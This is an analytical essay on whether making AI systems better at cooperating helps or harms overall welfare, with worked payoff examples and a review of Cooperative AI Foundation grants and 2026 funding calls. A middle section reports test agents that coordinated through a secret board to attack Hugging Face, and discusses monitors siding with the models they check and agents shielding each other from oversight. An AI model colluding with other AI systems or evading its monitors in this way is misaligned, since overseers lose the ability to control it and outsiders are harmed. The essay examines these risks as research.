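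This objection is weaker if the designers limit what agents can negotiate. If the system permits only equal splits, both agents get 3 and negotiating skill again gives no advantage. Such a rule would be too crude for most real deals, where the parties contribute different amounts, but designers can test a system with agents of unequal ability and check whether the weakest agent gains. Companies already have strong reasons to build better negotiators, so a contract system may add little pressure to do so. Some competence will always be necessary, though. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games even tiny individual errors can destroy almost all the welfare that perfect players would have achieved.

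The harder problem is that infrastructure can make a group more capable without making any member more capable. Dafoe and colleagues cite cryptocurrencies, the dark web and their reputation systems, which help criminals cooperate. Contracts could similarly help agents threaten someone together. Testing each agent alone would miss this, so researchers also need to measure what the group can do to outsiders before and after it gets the new infrastructure.

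## Is more cooperation among AI systems good on balance?

If researchers made a group better at cooperating without making its members more capable in any other way, the members would gain, but people outside the group might lose more. Not knowing whether the net effect of an action is good or bad is called sign uncertainty. It is a more serious problem than not knowing the size of the effect, because a funder who mistakes a harm for a benefit does damage as well as wasting money.

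Dafoe and colleagues tentatively proposed the "Hypothesis that Broad Cooperative Competence is Beneficial", which holds that large increases in the ability to cooperate tend to improve overall welfare if many parties share in them. They argued that cooperation directly benefits those who take part, that gains in coercive skill on opposing sides tend to cancel out, and that larger cooperative groups have done better in evolution and history than smaller parasitic or rival ones.

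*CLR's work on multi-agent systems*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, calls making powerful AI systems more cooperative "robustly valuable for everybody interested in shaping the long-run future". The centre's main worry is that AI systems might deliberately cause suffering on a vast scale.

### Harm to outsiders

Cooperation by definition improves the welfare of those who cooperate, so Dafoe and colleagues treat harm to outsiders as a second-order effect. They expect the direct gains to outweigh this harm in many cases, but acknowledge that the balance depends on the social context. Greater cohesion within one country, for example, can endanger its rivals.

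In a hypothetical population, a share *s* of people cooperate and gain *b* each, while the others lose *h* each. The average effect per person is *sb* − (1 − *s*)*h*, which is positive only if *s* is greater than *h*/(*b* + *h*). With invented values of 3 for *b* and 6 for *h*, more than two-thirds of the population must cooperate for the gains to exceed the losses.

This calculation overstates the harm small groups do, because it assumes that a group of ten harms each outsider as much as a group of a million. If each outsider's loss instead grows with the size of the group and equals 6*s*, the threshold falls to one half.

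| Share who cooperate | Average effect if each outsider loses 6 | Average effect if each outsider loses 6*s* |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | −3.75 | −0.38 |
| 50% | −1.50 | 0 |
| 75% | +0.75 | +1.13 |
| 90% | +2.10 | +2.16 |

Under either assumption, the hypothesis depends on many parties sharing in the gains. Lee's simulated price-fixing does not meet that condition, since the four sellers together gained less than their customers lost. Even at 90 percent of the population, the remaining tenth loses.

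Dafoe and colleagues add that people have an interest in helping others become better cooperators, which should widen the group over time. This holds when members gain by producing something together, because each new member adds to what the group produces. When the gains come from outsiders, as in a cartel, each new member leaves fewer people to take from, so the group has a reason to stay small.

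### Coercive skills that don't cancel out

Dafoe and colleagues compare coercive skill to skill at chess, where two rivals who both train hard gain little advantage over each other. They think this comparison holds best for coercion that only transfers wealth.

The comparison assumes that both sides improve at about the same time. In the earlier punishment example, Column got 1 when nobody could punish, 0 when only Row could, and 3 when both could. If Row learns to punish ten rounds before Column does, Column loses 10 points in the meantime and doesn't get them back when it learns too. Row may also use its lead to stop Column from catching up.

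Destructive threats are harder to cancel. In the earlier threat game, two sides that could both make binding commitments ended up with payoffs of −1 and −5, worse than if neither could. Dafoe and colleagues reply that deterrence often prevents such outcomes. They point out that nuclear weapons have not made the world more destructive, because leaders who have them act much more cautiously towards each other.

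The Center on Long-Term Risk draws a less comforting lesson from the same history. In the Cuban missile crisis, both governments would have considered total nuclear war a moral catastrophe, yet they came close to starting one. The center argues that even a superintelligent Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have been sure of avoiding war, because two skilled bargainers can still have incompatible ideas of an acceptable deal.

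The absence of nuclear war so far is weak evidence that deterrence is safe. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 percent in every year since 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, the chance of 77 years without one would still be 46 percent. At the same annual risk, the chance of nuclear war over the next century would be 63 percent.

### What history leaves out

The historical argument starts with what biologists call the major transitions in evolution, in which single cells joined into organisms and individuals into colonies. Humans then went from tribes to cities, states and global trade. Dafoe and colleagues infer from this history that better cooperation will plausibly favour larger and more inclusive groups.

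But looking only at the groups that survived hides the losses of those that failed. Suppose 100 tribes try to unite with their neighbours. Ten succeed and gain 5 points each, and 90 fail and lose 1 point each. The total is −40, but a historian who studies just the lasting unions will find only gains.

Groups can also succeed without making their members better off, because natural selection favours groups that spread. Most cells in a body, for example, no longer reproduce independently. Cooperation can harm outsiders too. A state may grow by conquering its neighbours, and large-scale human cooperation produced factory farming. People could be in a similar position to farmed animals if AI systems formed the next large cooperative group without them.

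### When AI systems side with one another

In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing launched a cyberattack on the AI company Hugging Face. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the research organisations METR and Redwood Research studied how the agents cooperated through a secret messaging board. Better cooperation among the agents would have made the attack more dangerous.

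It is unclear why the agents cooperated. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) notes that some of them seemed to sacrifice their own chances of success to help the group. They may have valued the other agents for their own sake, valued them only as a means to their goals, or not drawn a sharp line between themselves and the others. Developers need to know the reason because using different models for different agents might weaken cooperation that comes from similarity but have little effect on cooperation that comes from concern for others.

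AI agents that care about each other's welfare could undermine human oversight by trying to protect each other from it. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that confining, monitoring, modifying and shutting down AI systems are standard safety measures that AI welfare researchers also count as possible harms to those systems. Safety schemes in which one model checks another's work fail if the monitor sides with the model it is monitoring. On the other hand, the paper suggests that agents might behave more predictably and safely if others treat them well.

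Cooperation among AI systems could also reduce the share people receive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which competition among AI systems increases the human share. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose some people can produce 10 units with the best AI system, 8 with the second best and 3 alone, and that a system gets nothing if nobody works with it. The second system would accept a tiny share of the 8, so the best one must offer the people about 8. If the two systems agree not to outbid each other, they need to offer the people only slightly more than 3.

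Competition protects people in this way only while AI systems need them. In the model, the value of human cooperation falls to zero once AI systems stop needing people, however many systems there are.

The same model includes a case where cooperation among AI systems would help people. If several systems care somewhat about people, each benefits when another gives people something, so each would rather let the others give. Suppose three systems each value one unit in human hands at 0.4 of a unit of their own. A system that gives away 1 unit gets back only 0.4 in value, so none of them gives. If they can make a binding agreement to give 1 unit each, people receive 3 units, which each system values at 1.2, more than the 1 unit it gives. If each system values a unit in human hands at less than a third of a unit of its own, they have no reason to agree.

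Whether skill at making agreements helps people therefore depends on the AI systems' goals and what they are agreeing about. Making AI systems uncooperative in general would not be safe either. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that a system can follow its specification perfectly and still contribute to collective harm, even if nobody openly misuses it. Developers would ideally want shopping agents to reach deals with each other, but would not want monitors to make deals with the models they check. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Cooperative AI* worried that training for cooperation could help AI systems collude and so break a safety scheme that would otherwise work. The Foundation staff member who wrote the post agreed, and replied that detecting and preventing collusion was a priority of the Foundation's grant call at the time.

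### When research backfires

Research meant to prevent conflict can make it worse. In a 2019 research agenda for the Effective Altruism Foundation, Clifton warns that understanding credible commitment better could make threats more effective and more common. Clifton also mentions the argument that some uses of idealised models of rationality in Cold War strategy did more harm than good.

Findings about transparency could do good or harm. The agenda notes that a country that watches another closely is likely to notice if it starts building a doomsday device. But transparency can also encourage reckless commitments. In the game of Chicken, a driver has more reason to throw away the steering wheel if the other driver can see it happen. A theorem about mutually transparent agents could be useful to people in both situations, and its author can't control who reads it.

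The agenda recommends studying these dangers as a research topic in its own right, including how earlier formal research influenced important decisions, rather than stopping the work. It also raises the question of how much societies gain by restricting commitment. Contracts let people make binding promises to trade, but the law generally won't let someone make a threat binding by asking to be locked up if they don't carry it out. If such restrictions explain why commitment has mostly been beneficial, AI systems that aren't subject to them may not get the same benefits.

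### Acting without knowing the sign

One response, which Clifton and Martin favored at the 2022 seminar, is to measure a capability's effects before promoting it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends testing models' cooperative abilities and weaknesses, and whether interaction makes them better at manipulating, colluding or overriding safeguards. It also recommends studying how well such tests match real use. Measuring first is sensible, but it takes time, and companies will release agents in the meantime.

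Another response is to support only work that looks good in most scenarios. The Cooperative AI Foundation asks its students to name research problems that would be "robustly good to solve sooner rather than later". A commenter on *Cooperative AI* suggested rational crisis bargaining and surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards harmless targets. The commenter also suggested traits such as an aversion to violence and pleasure in others' success, though these are closer to values than skills.

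The weakness of this approach is that people can check only the scenarios they have thought of, so a work programme that passes now may fail when someone raises a new consideration. For example, surrogate goals look safe if no one considers whether they would make harmless threats more common.

The Foundation staff member took a third approach, seeing the field mainly as a study of capabilities that others are building anyway. This separates the effect of the capability from the effect of the research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new capability will do 100 points of harm a year, and that research on it brings the capability forward by one month, adding about 8 points of harm. If the research also reduces the yearly harm by 5 percent, it offsets the added harm in less than two years.

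This defence conflicts with the search for neglected work, because a funder can't justify a project by saying both that the market will neglect it and that others will build the same thing anyway. The defence is strongest for research on persuasion and bargaining, which companies already want, and weakest for new commitment devices.

### Cluelessness

All three responses assume that someone can eventually judge whether the overall effect is good. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) argues that nobody currently can, at least when the aim is to do the most good for everyone affected, however distant. Preferring one action on those grounds requires a reason to expect better consequences in total. DiGiovanni thinks people understand the consequences so crudely that any estimate of the total is arbitrary, and concludes that this aim gives them no reason to prefer any action over any other.

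Suppose, for example, that a grant for AI mediators would do 2 points of good in the next few years, and that its long-run effect could be anything from −10 to +12, depending on assumptions that nobody has good grounds to choose between. The total would then be between −8 and +14. If the near-term benefit rose to 3, the range would become −7 to +15, and we still couldn't tell whether the grant is better than doing nothing.

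DiGiovanni rejects the objection that unknown good and bad effects should cancel out, because ignorance about their direction doesn't make them exactly equal. When people learn of a new danger, such as collusion between monitors and the models they check, they should also change their minds about what else they may have missed, and it is unclear by how much. Forecasters do better than chance on hard political questions, but DiGiovanni argues that success over a few years on familiar subjects is weak evidence that their guesses about superintelligence or the settlement of space are worth something.

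The argument has held up under organised criticism but is not generally accepted. Aldred's *Results cluelessness critiques competition* (2026) reports that 76 essays challenged it and that the judges did not significantly change their minds. DiGiovanni and Clifton were two of the three judges, so the verdict is weaker evidence than one from outsiders would have been.

One prize-winning essay offered a way to rule out some actions. Suppose action A is worth 10 under one set of assumptions and −10 under another, action B is worth −10 and 10, and action C is worth −1 under both. Tossing a coin between A and B is worth 0 on average under either set, which is better than C. The essay recommends ruling out actions like C and choosing one that is uniquely best under some plausible assumptions. One judge found the argument neat but thought it gave the chosen action very thin support, because that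 action may look terrible under other assumptions.

DiGiovanni says that honesty, compassion and other values can still guide people who accept that they are clueless about total consequences. The argument also gives no special reason to avoid research on cooperation, because it applies equally to not funding that research.

People who reject the argument should consider which step they reject, since this affects what they should fund. Those who set aside the effects they can't estimate should favour work with near-term benefits, such as protecting shoppers from fraud. Those who trust their best guesses about the long run should include even strange possibilities in those guesses. Those who think only cautious steps are justified might save their money until they know more. One commenter rejected the conclusion itself, doubting that risks such as commitment races could outweigh the intuitive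 benefits of promoting cooperation.

### Settling the sign in one setting

DiGiovanni accepts that people can compare actions when they understand the mechanisms well and have a record of success in similar cases. An experiment on one capability in one setting could meet that standard, even if nobody can calculate the effect on the distant future.

Researchers could study discerning listening among shopping agents by running many copies of an online marketplace and varying the share of buyers whose agents have the skill. In the earlier example, a seller gained 10 from a lie the buyer believed and lost 20 from a lie the buyer saw through. If 10 percent of buyers can spot lies, a seller gains 7 on average by lying, so sellers lie and the skill protects only the buyers who have it. If 50 percent can, a seller loses 5 on average by lying, so sellers stop and everyone is safer. Researchers who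 only compared buyers within the second market would find no difference between those with and without the skill, and might wrongly conclude that it is useless.

The experiment has to last long enough for sellers to adapt, because a seller who learns to pick out gullible buyers will keep lying to them. Researchers would also need to record the effects on sellers and on people outside the market, and repeat the experiment with agents instructed to misuse the skill.

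They would also have to separate the skill from other causes of cooperation. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* shows one way to do this, by distinguishing models that could do the task but withheld help from models that struggled to do it. Tiny incentives improved the first kind, and explicit protocols improved the second. If a marketplace changed its incentives or protocols while upgrading its agents, a better result would be poor evidence about the upgrade.

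The case for the skill would be strong if total welfare rose at every level of adoption, no group lost more than a limit set in advance, and the gains lasted after sellers adapted. If total welfare rose when half the buyers had the skill but fell when only a tenth did, a funder should support it only with a plan for getting it to most buyers quickly.

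## What was funded after 2020

Funders have had to choose projects without results from such experiments. The Cooperative AI Foundation is the best case for comparing stated criteria with actual spending, because it adopted differential progress as an aim and publishes its grants.

### The founding money

In May 2021 the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit, committed 15 million dollars to the new Cooperative AI Foundation. In the foundation's founding notice, the donor described its focus as research on improving the quality of life of future generations. The donor later became Polaris Ventures and is now Macroscopic Ventures. The EA Forum's *Macroscopic Ventures* lists the donor's interests as conflict, the misuse of AI by malevolent or fanatical people, and the welfare of AI systems. The donor gave away about 30 million dollars in 2025.

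The Cooperative AI Foundation made its first two grants in 2021 and announced them before it was ready to take applications. One helped Vincent Conitzer, the game theorist behind disarmament games and safe Pareto improvements, start a laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University. The other paid for a researcher in Jakob Foerster's new group at Oxford. Both grants came before Clifton and Martin presented differential progress at the 2022 seminar.

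The table lists the 17 grants that the Cooperative AI Foundation had published by July 2025. Four more from that year had not yet been published. The Foundation doesn't sort its grants by capability, so the capabilities in the first column are a judgement based on its summaries.

| Capability | Recipients | Amount | Years | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding others | Halpern (Cornell) | $123,682 | 2023–25 | Defining and signalling intentions |
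| Understanding others | Gerstenberg and Sadigh (Stanford) | $500,000 | 2024–25 | How people judge helping and hindering |
| Understanding others | Vinitsky (New York University) | $150,974 | 2024–25 | Learning new partners' conventions quickly |
| Commitment | Gerstgrasser and Parkes (Harvard) | $140,000 | 2024 | Leaders who commit first |
| Influence on other learners | Foerster and Schroeder de Witt (Oxford) | £166,370 | 2021–23 | Learning among agents that also learn |
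| Influence on other learners | Khan (University College London) | £10,000 | 2023 | Opponent shaping in more complex games |
| Aggregation and mediation | Procaccia (Harvard) | $233,264 | 2024–25 | Combining many people's preferences |
| Aggregation and mediation | Doshi-Velez (Harvard) | $213,707 | 2024–27 | Help for humanitarian negotiators |
| Measurement | Hadfield-Menell (MIT) | $134,175 | 2023–24 | The Melting Pot contest |
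| Measurement | Jaques and Levine (Washington, Berkeley) | $450,000 | 2023–25 | Negotiation and deception by language models |
| Measurement | Chakraborty and Wellman (Michigan) | $347,424 | 2024–26 | How cooperative new AI agents are |
| Coercion | Hatz (Uppsala) | 639,830 kronor | 2025–26 | Measuring coercive abilities |
| How cooperation and conflict arise | Barfuss (Bonn) | €172,000 | 2023–25 | Unplanned cooperation in large groups |
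| How cooperation and conflict arise | Kleiman-Weiner (Washington) | $293,574 | 2024–26 | Norms among self-interested agents |
| How cooperation and conflict arise | Taylor (Center on Long-Term Risk) | £74,344 | 2025–26 | How training might produce spite |
| General theory | Conitzer (Carnegie Mellon) | $500,000 | 2021–25 | Game theory for AI agents |
| Governance | Stockholm International Peace Research Institute | 373,000 kronor | 2025 | Risks to international peace |

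The grants total about $3.7 million, a quarter of the founding commitment, at rough exchange rates of $1.30 to the pound, $1.10 to the euro and 10 kronor to the dollar. The Foundation has also spent money on contests, fellowships, summer schools and staff. The EA Forum's *Polaris Ventures* records that the donor gave Conitzer's laboratory another $3 million directly in 2021. With that gift, the laboratory received more than the other 16 grants provided in total.

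### Money for double-edged skills

Grants for work on understanding others, commitment, and influence on other learners come to about $1.1 million, just under a third of the total. The Foundation describes these skills as useful for harm as well as cooperation.

Gerstgrasser and Parkes worked on Stackelberg equilibria, in which a leader commits to a strategy and the other players choose their best replies. They wanted to find commitments that lead the others to cooperate. In the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, a search that maximises the sum of the payoffs would have Row promise to cooperate whenever Column does. A search that maximises Row's own payoff would choose a lopsided promise like the 40 percent one. The method is the same in both cases, so whoever sets the objective determines who benefits.

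Opponent shaping can likewise teach another agent either to cooperate or to accept extortion. Khan's grant for it was the smallest of the 17. Foerster's was larger, and it was broader because the Oxford group studies how agents can take account of others' learning and "possibly even influence" it.

The three grants on understanding others are harder to judge. Halpern set out to define intention, including a group's shared intention. Such a definition could help an agent read its opponents, but Halpern also planned ways for agents to reward or punish each other according to how reliably they signal their intentions. Those incentives work more like a reputation system and should help honest agents most. Vinitsky wanted agents to learn a stranger's norms and preferences from a few encounters, which would also help a swindler. But Vinitsky planned to test the agents against exploitative strategies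 and to measure whether they form alliances that benefit all their members.

Gerstenberg and Sadigh ask people to watch agents interact and judge who helped or hindered whom. They hypothesize that these judgements depend on what an agent caused and what its actions reveal about its intentions. Their computer model simulates what would have happened had the agent acted differently. An overseer could use the model to assign responsibility after an accident, but an agent could also use it to do harm without looking hostile.

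### Money that fits the criteria better

Procaccia's project concerns an AI system that serves a group of people who want different things. The system would infer each person's preferences from their behaviour, then combine them by voting or by choosing the policy with the highest Nash welfare, the product of everyone's utilities.

Suppose policy A gives two people 4 units of utility each, and policy B gives the first person 9 and the second 1. The sum favours B, by 10 to 8, but the product favours A, by 16 to 9. If the second person's utility is measured in units a tenth as large, their numbers become 40 and 10. The sum now favours A, by 44 to 19, and the product still favours A, by 160 to 90. Ranking policies by the product, known as Nash welfare, therefore doesn't require comparing the strength of different people's preferences, which nobody knows how to measure. It also penalises lopsided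 outcomes that a sum can hide. However, it leaves out people outside the group, and software that infers people's preferences from their behaviour could also help someone exploit them.

Doshi-Velez's project combines AI that proposes coalition-building strategies with language models that extract key facts from case files, and the researchers will test it with frontline negotiators. It fits the neglect criterion well because aid organisations are a small market, so companies have little reason to build such tools for them. It does less well on the robustness criterion, because advice on forming coalitions could help an armed group as well as an aid worker.

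Conitzer's grant is the hardest to classify. Safe Pareto improvements are among the few ideas that seem to help with conflict without strengthening threats, but a general theory of how AI agents should commit is also the kind of research that Clifton warned could make threats more effective. Counting the grant as work on double-edged skills raises their share from 31 to 44 percent. If it is grouped with aggregation and mediation instead, their combined share is about a quarter.

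### Money for studying the skills

The remaining grants, about 44 percent of the total, mostly study cooperation and conflict without trying to make agents better at either. Hatz's project is the clearest example, and the only one whose summary describes its subject as dual-use. Taylor investigates whether having more behaviour consistent with a goal such as spite in a model's training data makes the model more likely to acquire that goal in later reinforcement learning. Barfuss asks when large groups of learning agents start to cooperate even though no designer intended it.

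Jaques and Levine wanted to measure negotiation, deception, modelling of other agents and moral reasoning, partly to defend against models that deceive or coerce. They also hoped to develop better algorithms for cooperating in conversation. If their grant counts as work on understanding others, that category grows from 21 to 33 percent of the total.

Chakraborty and Wellman plan to score agents by results, which rewards both willingness to help others and skill at helping. This makes sense for comparing products, but a funder interested in differential progress needs to know whether an agent has become more willing to cooperate or more skilled, and a single score cannot show that.

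None of the 17 grants is mainly about verification between agents, surrogate goals or training agents to resist lies, although these look stronger on the criteria than most of the funded skills. None of the grant summaries discusses whether companies would have done the work anyway, but the summaries are short, and reviewers may have considered the question privately.

### How the calls changed

The Cooperative AI Foundation deliberately accepted proposals on almost any topic within Cooperative AI for its first open grant programme, in 2024. In a strategy paper (Cooperative AI Foundation, 2024), it was more cautious about the purpose of the research. It described the aim as to "control" cooperation, because encouraging cooperation between AI systems might sometimes be undesirable.

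In 2025 the Cooperative AI Foundation put evaluation first in its list of research areas for applicants. Its two priorities were measuring what AI systems can do and what they tend to do. It also invited research into whether it is possible to develop beneficial cooperative capabilities ahead of harmful ones, which it had described as an aim since 2022. It said it was particularly likely to fund work on definitions and metrics that distinguish good uses of a capability from bad ones.

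The Cooperative AI Foundation was interested in tendencies including fairness, spite and vengefulness. In *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Propensities*, it points out that a tendency to punish can support cooperation or provoke conflict, depending on the context. It didn't want agents that cooperate unconditionally, because others would exploit them and few people would deploy them. It was also less interested in research on agents with identical goals, because it believes the most important failures occur when goals differ.

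The published grants moved in the same direction. The only three that started in 2025 went to Taylor, Hatz and the Stockholm institute, and all three fund research on dangers rather than work to improve a skill. Together, though, they are worth only about 200,000 dollars.

The joint call of June 2026 offered far more. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) announced up to $10 million, with Google's charitable arm, Google.org, as a further supporter. Individual projects can receive up to $1 million to build realistic test environments, study large populations of agents, strengthen existing infrastructure, or develop oversight methods.

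In the infrastructure part, the funders want researchers to stress-test systems for identity, reputation and commitment. For example, an agent might make a commitment by delegating a decision to a simpler program whose code the other side can inspect. The Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners are especially interested in "mutually conditional commitments", limits on the authority an agent can pass to a helper, and ways to prove that an agent has withdrawn that authority. They also want defences against malicious delegates. Dafoe and colleagues had asked six years earlier whether multilateral commitment favours cooperation, and the funders are now offering money for a version of it with safeguards.

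The exclusions are stricter than in any earlier call. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Out-of-Scope Topics* rules out work aimed mainly at increasing agents' abilities, "including their general cooperative capabilities", unless it has a clear safety motivation. Adding a safety analysis at the end doesn't make such a project eligible. It also excludes AI for human cooperation, training individual agents to be more cooperative without testing the effect on the wider system, and games too simple to represent real deployments.

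Several of the earlier grants would not meet these rules. Doshi-Velez's tool helps humans negotiate, and the Stockholm institute's study appears to be non-technical. Researchers working on opponent shaping, Stackelberg leaders and public goods games would have to show that their results apply to current AI agents with tools and memory.

The funders planned to announce awards in autumn 2026. As of its 9 September post, a month after applications closed, the Cooperative AI Foundation's blog had listed none. Until the funders publish the awards, outsiders can't tell how strictly the reviewers applied the exclusions.

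### Who was available

The criteria are only one possible explanation for these choices, because a funder can support only the projects that people propose. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Updates to the CAIF Grant Program in 2025* (2024), it funded three projects in 2024 for about 660,000 pounds, less than half of what it had budgeted. A large majority of applications were out of scope, and the Foundation accepted none without conditions or revisions. It blamed itself for failing to explain what it wanted.

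Early-career interest was stronger. Tilli (2025), in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report*, writes that 150 people applied for the Foundation's first 16 doctoral fellowships. Experienced researchers with suitable projects seem to have been scarce, which would explain why the Foundation relied on people it already knew. Conitzer, Foerster and Jaques are among its advisers and Khan is an affiliate, though they may have taken these roles after receiving their grants. Their four grants make up about 32 percent of the total. The Foundation allows advisers to apply and gives outside reviewers an important role in assessing their applications.

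A shortage of proposals can explain much of the mix of funded projects, but the unspent money shows that the Foundation also turned projects away. It could have lowered its standards if it had wanted only to expand the field. Most of the rejected applications were out of scope, so the figures don't show how often reviewers rejected a project for fear of misuse.

### What the funders wanted

The donor's interest in AI conflict would explain the grants on coercion, spite and international peace without any theory of differential progress. That interest and the theory are hard to separate because the same people hold both. Clifton, who spoke at the 2022 seminar, is now a trustee of the Foundation and a grantmaker at Macroscopic Ventures. Macroscopic also invested early in the AI company Anthropic, but none of the published grants seems designed to help Anthropic's business.

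Google's interests matter more in the 2026 call. The company launched A2A, one of the protocols that the research might strengthen, and the funders say they would rather improve existing infrastructure than replace it. They argue that companies are already locked into the current protocols, so a safer rival would probably fail. That argument is reasonable, but the policy also suits Google, whose protocol is already established. Independent stress tests could embarrass Google as well as help it, and the published awards will show whether the reviewers chose any projects likely to embarrass it.

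### The arrival of real agents

Before 2023, few autonomous agents with different owners interacted, so researchers mostly had to study simulations. Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) explains the new funding call by saying that millions of agents built by different organisations will soon interact, and that most safety tests examine models one at a time. The Cooperative AI Foundation said in a 2026 job advertisement, *Chief Executive Officer*, that advanced agents were entering society much sooner than it had expected and that its priorities might have to change.

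The deployment of AI agents explains why the funders now want realistic test environments and work on actual protocols, but not why they exclude general cooperative skills. If misuse didn't concern them, having millions of agents in use would be a reason to make those agents better at cooperating. The exclusion is therefore the best evidence that the criteria affect funding. The funders could be excluding these skills because companies already pay for agents that negotiate well, as much as from fear of misuse.

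### Other sources of money

ARIA's Scaling Trust programme funds the verification tools that the Foundation's grants left out. Its budget of nearly 50 million pounds is more than four times the Foundation's founding commitment. ARIA makes further grants every quarter and expects its teams to publish their code. One team, at the Institute for Decentralized AI, is automating the design of protocols through which agents interact. Another, at the University of Edinburgh, is building an agent that reasons about the security of such protocols.

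The Institute for Decentralized AI also appears in the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, with a grant for work on overseeing networks of agents. The industry-backed fund gave more than $5 million to 11 grantees, many of them working on single systems or biosecurity. Two funders chose the same institute, which suggests that the pool of suitable teams is still small.

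This division explains the 2026 exclusions better than it explains the grants made before 2025. The joint call's funders, including ARIA, say they left out some topics because others were already pursuing them. But ARIA's programme started too late to explain why none of the Foundation's earlier grants went to a project mainly about verification.

Technical work against unequal access to capable agents may still lack a funder. The joint call excludes it, and its funders consider it a separate agenda. Yet whether a skill does good often depends on how widely it is shared. Punishment, mind-reading and bargaining skill all did most harm when only one side had them. The Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes RFP* comes closer to this problem. It seeks ways for AI systems to coordinate without giving all the power to one model, laboratory or government, but it isn't specifically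 about giving the weaker party in a negotiation an equally good agent.
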